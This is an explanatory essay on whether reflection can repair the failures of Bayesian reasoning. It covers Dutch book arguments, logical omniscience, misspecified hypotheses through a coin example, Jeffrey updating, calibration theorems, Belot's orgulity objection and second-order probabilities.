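# Can reflection repair the known failures of Bayesian reasoning? The arguments, and the evidence from artificial reasoners

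## Bayesian reasoning, where it fails, and the proposal to repair it by reflection

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a reasoner should believe things and how those strengths should change as evidence arrives. Its core ideas go back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, and philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers draw on the theory today. It describes an ideal reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, considers every hypothesis from the start, and changes its mind only when it observes something. No person or machine can meet this ideal. One reply is that a Bayesian could notice its own limits and correct for them by reasoning about its beliefs and methods. People have argued for this reply, modeled it formally, and tried versions of it on robots and language models.

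### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences. The first, coherence, applies at any single moment and requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative, the credences in all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The second, conditionalisation, governs how credences change over time. After someone learns E, their new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H given E, which is Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), where Cr is the old credence.

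Suppose a woman is walking to a bus stop, wondering whether the last bus has gone. Before she turns the corner, her credence that it has gone is 0.2. Her credence that the stop is empty is 0.9 if the bus has gone and 0.15 if it is still to come. She therefore gives 0.18 to the bus having gone and the stop being empty, 0.02 to the bus having gone and people waiting, 0.12 to the bus still being to come and the stop being empty, and 0.68 to the bus still being to come and people waiting. These credences, which she holds before taking in the evidence, are her prior. She turns the corner and finds nobody there. Both possibilities with people waiting drop to 0, and she scales up the other two until they sum to 1, keeping the ratio between them at three to two. Her credence that the bus has gone is now 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

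Neither norm specifies where the 0.2 should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add rules, such as requiring a reasoner to spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

The best-known argument for obeying the norms is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If credences fix the prices she will pay, she will give $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she has spent $105 to get $100. Defenders of the argument say the fault lies in her beliefs,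 because beliefs guide action and hers commit her to a loss that she could have found by arithmetic alone. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a similar argument for conditionalisation, in which three wagers, one made later than the other two, together cost a reasoner who violates it two cents whatever happens. Critics reply that some people dislike betting however confident they are, and that losing money is a practical failing rather than a defect in belief. The argument for conditionalisation also supports only planning to conditionalise on evidence one foresees, and leaves open what to do on learning something one had no plan for.

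### Three idealisations

Coherence requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything one's beliefs entail. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the credence in it is the sum of the credences in all possibilities, which is 1. If A entails B, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so the credence in B cannot be lower than the credence in A, however hard the entailment is to see.

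The Riemann hypothesis shows how demanding this is. It dates from 1859 and states that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even integers. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, used it as an example of something that people would be proud to prove and "simply can't". On 20 November 2026, however, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean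 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result from a separate check.

So a coherent reasoner who accepted those axioms should have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis all along. Imagine a mathematician in 2025 who was sure of the axioms and gave the hypothesis 0.95 because of the zeros people had computed. By the betting rule, she would have paid $5 for a ticket worth $100 if the hypothesis was false. The ticket pays nothing in any logically possible case where the axioms hold, so this single bet is a Dutch book. Yet 0.95 was a reasonable opinion in 2025, and certainty would have been rash. More generally, someone who has worked out more of the consequences of your beliefs than you have can make a Dutch book against you, as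 Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. More computing power would not remove the difficulty, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory.

One could ask less of the reasoner, as Ian Hacking did in 1967 when he suggested that a person may treat as possible anything she does not know to be false. Skipper and Bjerring object that even trivial entailments then don't have to constrain her credences. Hacking did still require that she be safe from a bookmaker who knows no more than she does, but as Ellery Eells pointed out, that makes her rational as long as she has not noticed her own incoherence. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding logically impossible worlds to the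 ones a reasoner considers. But if those worlds obey a weaker logic, the reasoner is omniscient about that logic, and if they obey none, she need not be able to reason at all.

The rule that credences sum to 1 over the listed possibilities also assumes realisability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a case down to influenza or pneumonia, at 0.5 each, but the patient has something else. A blood test gives a result that had a probability of 0.001 given influenza and 0.01 given pneumonia. Conditionalisation raises the doctor's credence in pneumonia, which the patient does not have, to 0.91. The result was very unlikely under both diagnoses, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the new credences. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", helps only if someone can say how likely the result would be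 under that hypothesis.

Even without realisability, a Bayesian reasoner has a guarantee about its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant describe each hypothesis as an expert whom the reasoner trusts more or less. If the reasoner starts by giving an expert a credence of 1/8, then the probability it gives to any whole sequence of observations is at least 1/8 of the probability the expert gave. Its total logarithmic score is therefore never more than three bits worse than that expert's, however long the sequence. This guarantee covers only prediction, and it is relative to the experts on the list. The reasoner's credences may still swing back and forth forever, its estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

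A Bayesian reasoner may also lose calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated reasoner gives events a probability of 80%, about 80% of them happen. A calibrated reasoner can still miss the truth. Abram Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of the repeating sequence 010101. Someone who treats each digit as a fair coin toss is calibrated, since half the digits are 1, but misses the pattern. Someone who keeps giving the digit 1 a probability of 1/3 misses the pattern and is also uncalibrated.

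The remaining idealisation is the rule that credences ought to change "by and only by" conditionalisation on new evidence, as it is standardly put. Someone asked whether 8,051 is prime might give it a credence of 0.4, since it is odd, does not end in 5 and is not divisible by 3. Then she notices that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into 83 × 97. Her credence rightly drops to 0, but the rule would have her keep it at 0.4 because she has no new evidence. This does not matter for an omniscient reasoner, who has nothing to learn by thinking, but it forbids everyone else one of the main ways of finding things out. Einstein's 1915 calculation about the orbit of Mercury is a famous example in the philosophy of science of learning in this way. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that conditionalisation is too rigid even when there is new evidence, because discovering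 that E is true can also change one's view of what makes E true, and so change the credences conditional on E that the rule holds fixed.

### What an ideal is for

Many Bayesians accept all this but don't see it as a serious problem. They treat the theory as an idealization, much as physicists study frictionless planes and add friction later. Some philosophers add that coherence is a standard for how credences ought to be, not for what anyone ought to do now, just as one can hold that there ought to be no war without prescribing any particular action. On that reading, the mathematician of 2025 fell short of an ideal but did nothing wrong.

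Richard Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* questions whether the Bayesian ideal is a more perfect version of reasoning. In Ngo's view, considering every way the universe could be and working out how each would unfold is simulating universes, which is a different activity from thinking. One commenter replied that a car engine designer should still know about the Carnot engine, the theoretical limit on how efficient a heat engine can be. That seems right as far as it goes, but the designer can use the Carnot limit to work out how much room for improvement is left. Coherence implies that the mathematician's 0.95 should have been 1 or 0, but she had no way of knowing which, and she needs advice she can follow without already knowing the answer.

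### Reflection as a repair

Demski has argued in several places that traditional Bayesian reasoning cannot properly handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes. In *Reflective Bayesianism* he nevertheless imagines a Bayesian who ponders these problems and ends up "escaping the trap". He thinks the trap consists largely of assumptions people make without noticing: that their own prior is the best one available, that thinking yields no information, and that the truth is already among the hypotheses they are considering. A reasoner can use Bayesian rules without believing any of these assumptions. Demski calls belief in the rules "simple" and belief in what would justify them "reflective".

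His example is again about factoring. A person who has to bet on the prime factors of large numbers may not know them, but she can have good reason to trust a set of probabilities whose definition includes running an accurate factoring program, and she can prefer those probabilities to her own before she knows what they are. If she then adopts them, she follows the recommendation of her old credences, but she makes a non-Bayesian update, a change of credence that is not conditionalisation on an observation. Similarly, a reasoner who suspects that the truth is missing from its list of hypotheses may prefer to add one, although conditionalisation has no step for doing so. A coherent reasoner would already be certain of the right factors and would learn nothing about them from the program's output, which is a problem for a strict Bayesian who answers that reading the output is an observation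 like any other.

Reflection may not repair these failures, because the reasoner doing the reflecting has the same limits as before. Its opinions about its own methods may be as incoherent or incomplete as its other opinions. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* thought that nothing good had come of asking how probable it is that our methods of reasoning are sound, then how probable that answer is, and so on. Another commenter pointed out that formal Bayesian method includes no method for inventing hypotheses, so a reasoner could discover that its list of hypotheses was defective and be no closer to a better one.

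Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reflection", which covers at least three activities. The doctor with the puzzling blood test could do any of them:

- **Assigning probabilities to one's own probabilities.** The doctor asks how far to trust the figure of 0.91, and gives a credence of, say, 0.6 that a more careful calculation would also come out above 0.8.
- **Judging whether one's model is adequate.** The doctor notices that the result had a probability of only 0.0055 with the two diagnoses taken together, and concludes that something is probably missing from the list. The figure was there in the calculation all along, as the number to divide by.
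- **Changing one's method as a result.** The doctor stops dividing all confidence between influenza and pneumonia, and looks for a third diagnosis or holds some credence back.

A reasoner can do one of these without the others. A doctor can carefully assign a probability to a probability without doubting the list of possible diagnoses. She can also doubt the list and still treat the patient for pneumonia. Showing that a Bayesian can have second thoughts therefore does not show that they will improve its beliefs.

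Four questions help in assessing any proposal of this kind. The first is which failure it addresses, since a method for estimating the probability of unproved theorems may do nothing for a doctor whose list of possible diagnoses omits the right one. The second is whether the repair is itself Bayesian. Some proposals add a hypothesis or a second level of probabilities and then conditionalise as before, while others give up conditionalisation or even coherence. The third is what the repair guarantees, and under what assumptions. A guarantee of good long-run behaviour is worth less if it depends on realisability, which is itself in doubt. The fourth is what anyone has tried on a working system, since a procedure can be proved to work and still take far too long to run.

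## A coin that fits neither hypothesis: why a Bayesian might prefer a non-Bayesian update

Demski's simplest example of a Bayesian who would do better to stop conditionalising is a reasoner with only two hypotheses about a coin. One is that the probability of heads is 1/3, and the other is that it is 2/3. The reasoner starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, but the coin is fair.

A head is twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, and a tail is half as probable. Conditionalisation therefore doubles the odds on the 2/3 hypothesis after every head and halves them after every tail, so the odds after any number of flips are 2^(heads − tails) to 1. If heads lead by one, the reasoner's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is 2/3. If they lead by two, it is 4/5, and if they lead by ten, it is 0.999.

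With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one at each flip with equal probability, and it almost surely passes through every whole number infinitely often. So the reasoner becomes 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads, loses that confidence, becomes 99.9% sure that it favours tails, and repeats this forever. Both hypotheses are false, and which one the reasoner believes at a given time depends on chance. The swings get slower, and the reasoner is very confident for most of the time between them. After 100 flips there is a 48% chance that its credence in one of the hypotheses is above 99%, and after 10,000 flips the chance is 94%.

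This makes the reasoner worse at predicting the flips. If it is scored by log loss, it loses −log₂ p bits when an outcome it gave probability p occurs. A reasoner that kept its credences at 50/50 would give heads a probability of 1/2 and lose exactly 1 bit per flip. A reasoner that is sure of either hypothesis loses 0.585 bits on the half of the flips that land on the side it favours and 1.585 bits on the others, an average of 1.085. In the long run, conditionalising therefore loses about 0.085 bits more per flip than staying at 50/50, and over the first 1,000 flips the expected extra loss is about 73 bits. This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee that the reasoner's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses, because the steady 50/50 mixture that beats them both is not one of those hypotheses.

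Statisticians have known about this behaviour for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a reasoner's credences need not converge when no hypothesis is true. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates "Berk's paradox" with a fair coin and two hypotheses equally far from the truth, one of which gives heads a probability of 0.45. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes the same random walk in comparisons of statistical models, and notes that in practice the credences often concentrate on one model, which makes the support for it look overwhelming.

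A reasoner can swing between two wrong hypotheses even without an exact tie. If the probability of heads were 0.500001, the 2/3 hypothesis would be slightly closer to the truth and would eventually win, but it would take about 250 billion flips for so small a bias to outweigh the random swings. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), a study of how biologists choose between evolutionary trees, found that the worse of two wrong models can often get strong support in large but finite datasets. This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.42 and the coin is fair, 0.42 soon dominates. The swings are only part of the problem, because even when the better hypothesis wins, the reasoner ends up sure of something false. With heads at 0.500001, it would settle on 2/3 and keep losing about 0.085 bits per flip.

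Demski suggests that it would help the reasoner to hold its credences at 50/50 or, better, to add "the coin is fair" to its list of hypotheses. Neither change is conditionalisation. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also argue that, in Berk's setting, a lone learner with wrong hypotheses may benefit from non-Bayesian updating.

### What would justify never departing from Bayes

Demski takes the distinction between simple and reflective belief from logic. Set theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, but the mathematicians who use it believe it is consistent and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski considers several beliefs that would turn a simple Bayesian, who merely follows the rules, into a reflective one.

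One is that **my prior is the best one available**. The argument for this is that any other set of credences has a worse expected score when judged by the reasoner's own, so the reasoner will never prefer a rival it can write out in full. But, as with the factoring program, it may prefer credences it has not yet seen, such as those of a friend who has examined the coin. Demski thinks that people who believe their prior is best are treating it as a record of how often each possible universe occurs.

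Another is that **thinking yields no information**. On this view, knowledge comes only from observation, so other people may have better credences, but nobody can reach better ones by thinking. Demski sees no way to justify this unless the reasoner has unlimited computing power. The coin is a counterexample, because the reasoner could work out before the first flip how its credences in the two hypotheses would change if the coin were fair.

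A reflective Bayesian might also believe that **the truth is on my list** of hypotheses. If it is, the reasoner will usually find it and then make the best decisions. The most plausible version of this belief is that the universe is intelligible, so a long enough list, such as a list of every computer program, must include a correct description. Demski once thought that the universe had to be mathematically describable, but now thinks this is well supported by evidence and might have been false.

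Longer lists can fail as well. Suppose the reasoner starts by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After r heads in n flips, it gives heads on the next flip a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), which works well for any coin with a fixed bias. But if the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, the proportion of heads and the forecasts both swing between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever. The reasoner could add a hypothesis about runs, but a critic could then look for a sequence that defeats the new list.

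A reasoner could hold the weaker belief that one hypothesis on its list is the best of them, even if none is true. Demski finds this much more plausible, and it gives most of the same theoretical results. The belief is false for the fair coin, because the two hypotheses are equally bad. Even when it is true, the reasoner can still predict poorly, as with the coin that lands heads with probability 0.500001.

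The last belief is that **I am calibrated, or could easily become so**. One argument for this is that people would correct any miscalibration they suspected, but they may not know in which direction their probabilities are off, and correcting them may itself be a non-Bayesian update. Demski's better argument is that keeping a record of one's forecasts and adjusting them seems easy, even when thinking of a new hypothesis is hard. However, staying calibrated is computationally difficult in general. The coin watcher is badly miscalibrated, because when it gives heads a probability near 2/3, heads come up only half the time.

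Demski also suggests how people come to hold such beliefs without noticing. An author states a result with its technical assumptions, a popular summary mentions that there were assumptions, and readers remember only the result.

### What the bookie has to know

The Dutch book argument for conditionalisation seems to rule out both changes, whatever the coin is like. Suppose a bookie knows that the reasoner plans to stay at 50/50 after the first flip. Before the flip, the reasoner's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis given heads is 2/3, so it will agree to buy a ticket for $40 if the coin lands heads. The ticket pays $60 if the 2/3 hypothesis is true. The reasoner will also bet $5 on heads at even money. If the coin lands tails, it loses the $5 bet and buys no ticket. If the coin lands heads, it wins $5 and buys the ticket for $40, but its credence is still 1/2, so it sells the ticket back for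 $30 and loses $5 overall.

The bookie could set this up only by knowing in advance that the reasoner's credence after heads would be less than 2/3. If it had turned out to be 0.9, the reasoner would have wanted $54 for a ticket that cost it $40, and the bookie would have had no sure profit. Dutch book arguments normally assume that the bookie knows no more than the reasoner, since losing money to someone better informed is not irrational. Demski concludes that a reasoner who knows how it will update should plan to conditionalise, but that the argument does not rule out unforeseen changes of mind. A bookie can therefore exploit a standing policy of staying at 50/50, but the argument does not apply to a reasoner who unexpectedly decides to return to 50/50 after watching its credences swing for a thousand flips.

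The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory on this freedom and called it radical probabilism. Jeffrey kept coherence at each moment, but dropped the requirement that every change of credence come from learning something for certain. Suppose the coin watcher sees the first flip in bad light and becomes 80% confident that it was heads. Jeffrey updating takes a weighted average of what the reasoner would believe after heads and what it would believe after tails:

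new Cr(H) = 0.8 × Cr(H given heads) + 0.2 × Cr(H given tails)

For the 2/3 hypothesis this gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. If the reasoner were certain of heads, the formula would reduce to conditionalisation. Jeffrey saw the formula as one permissible way to update, not as a new law. The formula leaves the credences given heads and given tails unchanged, and the bookie can enforce that only on a reasoner who knows how it will update. Someone who has no idea how they would react to a surprising proof may reasonably adopt credences that no such formula would produce.

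Some constraints remain. A reasoner's current credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, because otherwise a bookie could profit by trading bets on the proposition against bets on the reasoner's future opinion. Demski also argues that credences should eventually settle down. With a fair coin, a bookie could profit forever by buying a $60 ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis from the coin watcher for $20 whenever tails lead by one and selling it back for $40 when heads lead by one.

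The argument for convergence is weaker than an ordinary Dutch book, because if the coin really favoured tails, the bookie might never be able to sell the last ticket. Demski argues that beliefs are still faulty if they let a bookie win without limit while risking only a limited amount. This standard comes from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* asked how a theory that only generalises Bayesianism could guarantee convergence when Bayesianism does not. Demski conceded that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization" and that the guarantee needs assumptions beyond coherence.

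Radical probabilism would let the reasoner return to 50/50 between the two hypotheses, but it would not allow the better option of adding the fair coin as a third hypothesis. Jeffrey's updates can change a credence in almost any way except to raise it from zero, and the reasoner gave the fair coin zero credence.

### What the reasoner expects of itself

That zero also makes it hard to see why the reasoner would want to change its method. The reasoner is certain that the coin's bias is either 1/3 or 2/3. If that were true, someone who knew which would have an average log loss of 0.918 bits per flip. The reasoner expects to find out, so it expects that staying at 50/50 would increase its loss by about 0.082 bits per flip in the long run. In fact, staying there would reduce its loss by 0.085 bits per flip. By the reasoner's own estimate, conditionalising is the better policy, and it has no reason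 to plan for a possibility it has ruled out.

Demski answers that the real world is never on the reasoner's list of hypotheses, because a reasoner that is part of the world cannot hold a complete description of it. The zero probability reflects only which hypotheses the reasoner managed to write down. This gives a person good reason not to take the zero literally, but a reasoner that does take it literally cannot use that advice.

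In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each day for the next, knowing everything that has happened so far. Someone then selects days to check, using any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather is known, such as including days when the forecast is close to 30%. If the set keeps growing, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the gap between the proportion of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days will shrink to zero. This is because the forecaster always expects the next error, the outcome minus the forecast, to be zero on average. The errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game, and their average shrinks to zero. The result depends on the forecaster learning the outcomes along the way. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist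 View of Calibration*, point out that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated.

Suppose for years the temperature has been above the forecaster's median on 80% of days. A sensible person would start forecasting higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has already taken those years into account in today's median, and still gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that today's temperature will be above it. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." The coin watcher is in the same position, with a record it was certain it would never have.

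Dawid found this hard to accept, because forecasters are often miscalibrated and a reasoner should not give probability zero to something that could easily happen. He recommends treating one's own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and modify or replace when its predictions go wrong. He admits that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve later forecasts. A forecaster could avoid the conflict only with a prior that corrected its own calibration whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

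The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He argued that a forecaster with a complete prior would already have stated how to respond to every possible record, including a bad one, and so would have no reason to change anything when a bad record arrived. He added that no finite run of forecasts settles what will happen in the long run. This is a fair defence of a forecaster who has considered everything, but he also said that nobody could do so, and the coin watcher certainly has not.

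### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that the trouble is not limited to short lists of hypotheses. Belot imagines a reasoner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, that is, whether it repeats some block forever. The reasoner's prior can give some probability to every possible beginning, so no finite run of digits could surprise it the way the fair coin ought to surprise the coin watcher.

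Any finite run of digits could begin either a periodic or a non-periodic sequence. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the reasoner has seen, some further digits would bring its credence in "periodic" to at least 1/2 and others would take it below 1/2. An adversary can then alternate between digits that make the reasoner think the sequence is periodic and digits that make it think the opposite, so that it changes its mind forever, much as the coin watcher does. With a prior that is not open-minded, the reasoner can become permanently committed to the wrong answer. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and adjusting it to handle some of them still leaves infinitely many others.

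Belot shows that failure is typical for open-minded priors in a sense that comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits. If two players build the sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits, a player who wants the reasoner to fail can always make that happen, whatever the other does. Any method of guessing, Bayesian or not, faces the same difficulty. Belot objects that a Bayesian must assign probability zero to its own failure, so someone who picks a prior as a good way to tackle the problem but thinks it might not work is incoherent. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

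Many philosophers have replied, and some accept the certainty but deny that it is a fault. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, quotes Brian Skyrms's point that a Bayesian should not ask why the truth could not lie in a set to which it assigns probability zero, since that probability is its own degree of belief. This explains why the reasoner feels no doubt, but the coin watcher could say the same while its predictions went wrong.

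Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that using Belot's notion of what is typical as a standard for credences would itself require extreme opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. In the topological sense, it is untypical for the proportion of heads in an endless series of flips to settle at 1/2, yet anyone who believes a coin is fair should be certain that it will. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never asked reasoners to match their credences to what is typical. They read him as objecting that Bayesianism forbids modesty, and one can object to that without holding that modesty is obligatory.

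Others change the theory. Adam Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, would drop countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Without that rule, a coherent reasoner can give its own failure a positive probability. Critics reply that dropping it also allows a reasoner to expect that it may become certain of something false. Brian Weatherson would replace exact credences with imprecise ones.

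Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry disappears if one considers a very large but finite number of observations rather than infinitely many. Zaffora Blando shows that success is also typical in Belot's sense for several natural classes of question, although every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which it is not. Both replies narrow the objection for questions about infinite sequences, but neither helps the coin watcher, which can expect to be 73 bits behind after 1,000 flips.

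### Advice without a procedure

A reasoner that is certain the coin has a bias of 1/3 or 2/3 is also certain that its credences will settle. This leaves a gap in Demski's argument that a simple Bayesian can prefer a non-Bayesian update because it believes its credences might never settle. To prefer the update, the reasoner needs an opinion outside its prior about the coin, such as a suspicion that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The example therefore works for a person who uses the two hypotheses as a tool and has other views about how good the tool is, which is close to what Dawid recommends, but not for a reasoner whose prior contains everything it believes.

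Demski offers little practical help to a reasoner with such doubts. Demski had hoped to develop new tools for reasoning with probabilities that openly break Bayes' rule, but admits to having none. Demski's advice is to notice ordinary changes of mind that conditionalisation describes badly, and to avoid departing from Bayes in ways that one could have predicted. Demski also suggests telling other people how strongly one's evidence favours a claim, not just how confident one is, so that they can combine that evidence with their own.

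The coin watcher could keep a record of its forecasts. It would find that heads came up half the time when it had forecast a probability near 2/3, and changing those forecasts to 1/2 would remove the loss. It could instead reserve some credence for "none of these", or count each flip as weaker evidence, though halving the weight of every flip would only slow the swings. It would still have to decide when its record was bad enough to justify a change. Dawid found no clear logical principle for deciding this, and Demski does not supply one.

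## Probabilities of probabilities: what a second level adds

The coin watcher can express doubt about its forecasts, without leaving probability theory, by giving those forecasts probabilities of their own. A second-order probability is a probability assigned to a statement about a probability, such as a credence of 0.7 that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The idea is appealing because a single number does not distinguish a well-founded opinion from a guess. Someone may give 0.5 to heads on a coin she has tossed a thousand times and also, as a guess, 0.5 to the claim that Vienna lies further north than Ulaanbaatar. Some critics reject the whole Bayesian approach because it seems unable to represent this difference, but *Towards a Bayesian theory of second-order uncertainty* proposes extending it instead.

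The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the subjective theory of probability, was also drawn to second-order probabilities. He imagined someone who gives each of the 32 possible results of five coin tosses a probability of 1/32, but who also thinks that four or five heads are more likely than heads on the first two tosses. By her own figures, the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so her opinions are incoherent, and the theory gives her no way to decide which one to give up. In practice, people keep the opinions they feel sure of. Savage wondered whether second-order probabilities could measure how sure people feel, and decided that they could not.

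One of his objections, which he credited to Max Woodbury, is that the second level reduces to the first. If someone is 50% sure that the chance of heads is 0.4 and 50% sure that it is 0.8, her credence in heads is the average, 0.6. She will bet on the next toss exactly as if she had started with 0.6, so the second level seems to make no difference. His other objection is that if she can doubt her first-order probabilities, she can also doubt her second-order ones, and so on, with no obvious level at which to stop.

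### Trusting an expert

Some subjectivists doubted that second-order probabilities meant anything. Bruno de Finetti held that a probability judgement expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, so there seems to be nothing for a second probability to be about. Brian Skyrms answered that whether a person has a certain degree of belief at a certain time is a fact, and that de Finetti had admitted this. Kyburg recounts in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) that Skyrms and Hugh Mellor also argued that second-order probabilities capture psychological facts that first-order ones leave out, and help to describe how beliefs change. This partly answers Woodbury, because two people with the same average may react differently to the next observation.

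The two levels need a rule to connect them. The natural one is that, given that the probability of heads is 0.8, one's credence in heads should be 0.8. David Miller argued in 1966 that this rule leads to absurdity. He substituted "the probability of tails" for 0.8, so that, given that heads and tails are equally probable, one's credence in heads should equal the probability of tails. But if the two are equally probable, the rule also gives a credence of 1/2, so the probability of tails must be 1/2 for every coin, however biased. Skyrms pointed out that the rule holds for particular numbers, whereas "the probability of tails" is a description that refers to different numbers in different possibilities.

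Haim Gaifman, in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (2016), which first appeared in 1986, built a mathematical framework around the rule. A higher-order probability space has four parts: a set of possible worlds, a family of events, the reasoner's credences P, and an operation pr. For any event A and any interval Δ of numbers between 0 and 1, pr(A, Δ) is the event that the "true" probability of A lies in Δ. The true probability can be an objective chance, an expert's opinion, or the reasoner's own opinion at a later time. Since pr(A, Δ) is itself an event, it has a true probability as well, so this one operation generates every higher level. The main axiom is that

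P(A given pr(A, Δ)) lies in Δ,

and this must hold even if the reasoner also learns the true probabilities of other events. It follows that P(A) equals the expected value of the true probability of A.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 0.25 chance that tomorrow's forecast will give an 80% probability of rain, and a 0.75 chance that it will give 20%. If he trusts the forecaster completely, his own credence in rain must be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. In Gaifman's framework, full trust implies this averaging, which Woodbury saw as an objection.

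The axiom also stops the regress. Suppose the farmer learns all of the forecaster's probabilities. He is then certain what they are, and because his credences must match the forecaster's, the forecaster must be certain of them too. The forecaster therefore assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement about those probabilities, and a third level adds no information.

Few real reasoners are so sure of themselves. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) argues that rational people are very often unsure what opinions they should have, and that this uncertainty underlies most puzzles about disagreement. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Dorst (2020) models it by replacing the expert with "the rational credence function, whatever it is", which may assign a probability below 1 to being the rational one. Full trust of Gaifman's kind is then impossible. Dorst concludes that a rational person's opinions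 about the world need not closely match her opinions about what she ought to think.

If the expert is one's own later self, Gaifman's rule becomes the principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called Reflection:

Cr now (A, given that my later credence in A will be r) = r

Reflection implies the requirement from the previous section, that current credence equal the average of expected later credences. Critics replied with examples like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. A woman who expects to be 95% sure after six drinks that she can drive safely should not be 95% sure of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) restated the principle so that it covers vague opinions and does not depend on Dutch books. The examples still show that Reflection is good advice only for someone with reason to trust how her opinions will change. A reasoner who suspects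 a fault in her own method may lack that reason.

The coin watcher obeys Reflection. Given that it will one day be 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads, it is 99.9% sure of this now. Every step of its reasoning is coherent, even though the coin is actually fair.

### Two coins with the same forecast

The clearest case for a second level comes from comparing two reasoners who both give heads a probability of 0.5. Each has a beta distribution over the coin's bias, the probability of heads on any flip. Under Beta(a, b), the probability of heads on the next flip is a/(a + b), and each head adds 1 to a while each tail adds 1 to b. The first reasoner has Beta(1, 1), the even spread over all biases from the previous section. The second has Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95% of its weight on biases between 0.4 and 0.6, like the opinion of someone who has watched many flips.

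| Credence in | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| heads on the next flip | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| heads on both of the next two flips | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| heads, after seeing one head | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| heads, after seeing ten heads in a row | 0.917 | 0.545 |

The difference can affect decisions as well as forecasts. Suppose someone may bet up to 100 times on a coin, winning 90 cents for heads and losing a dollar for tails. If she knows the coin is fair, she loses 5 cents per bet on average and should refuse. If she knows it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, her credence in heads on the first toss is still 0.5. But she should bet once and continue only if she wins, which is worth $44.50 on average. A single bet loses 5 cents on average in both cases, so the advantage comes entirely from what she learns from the first toss.

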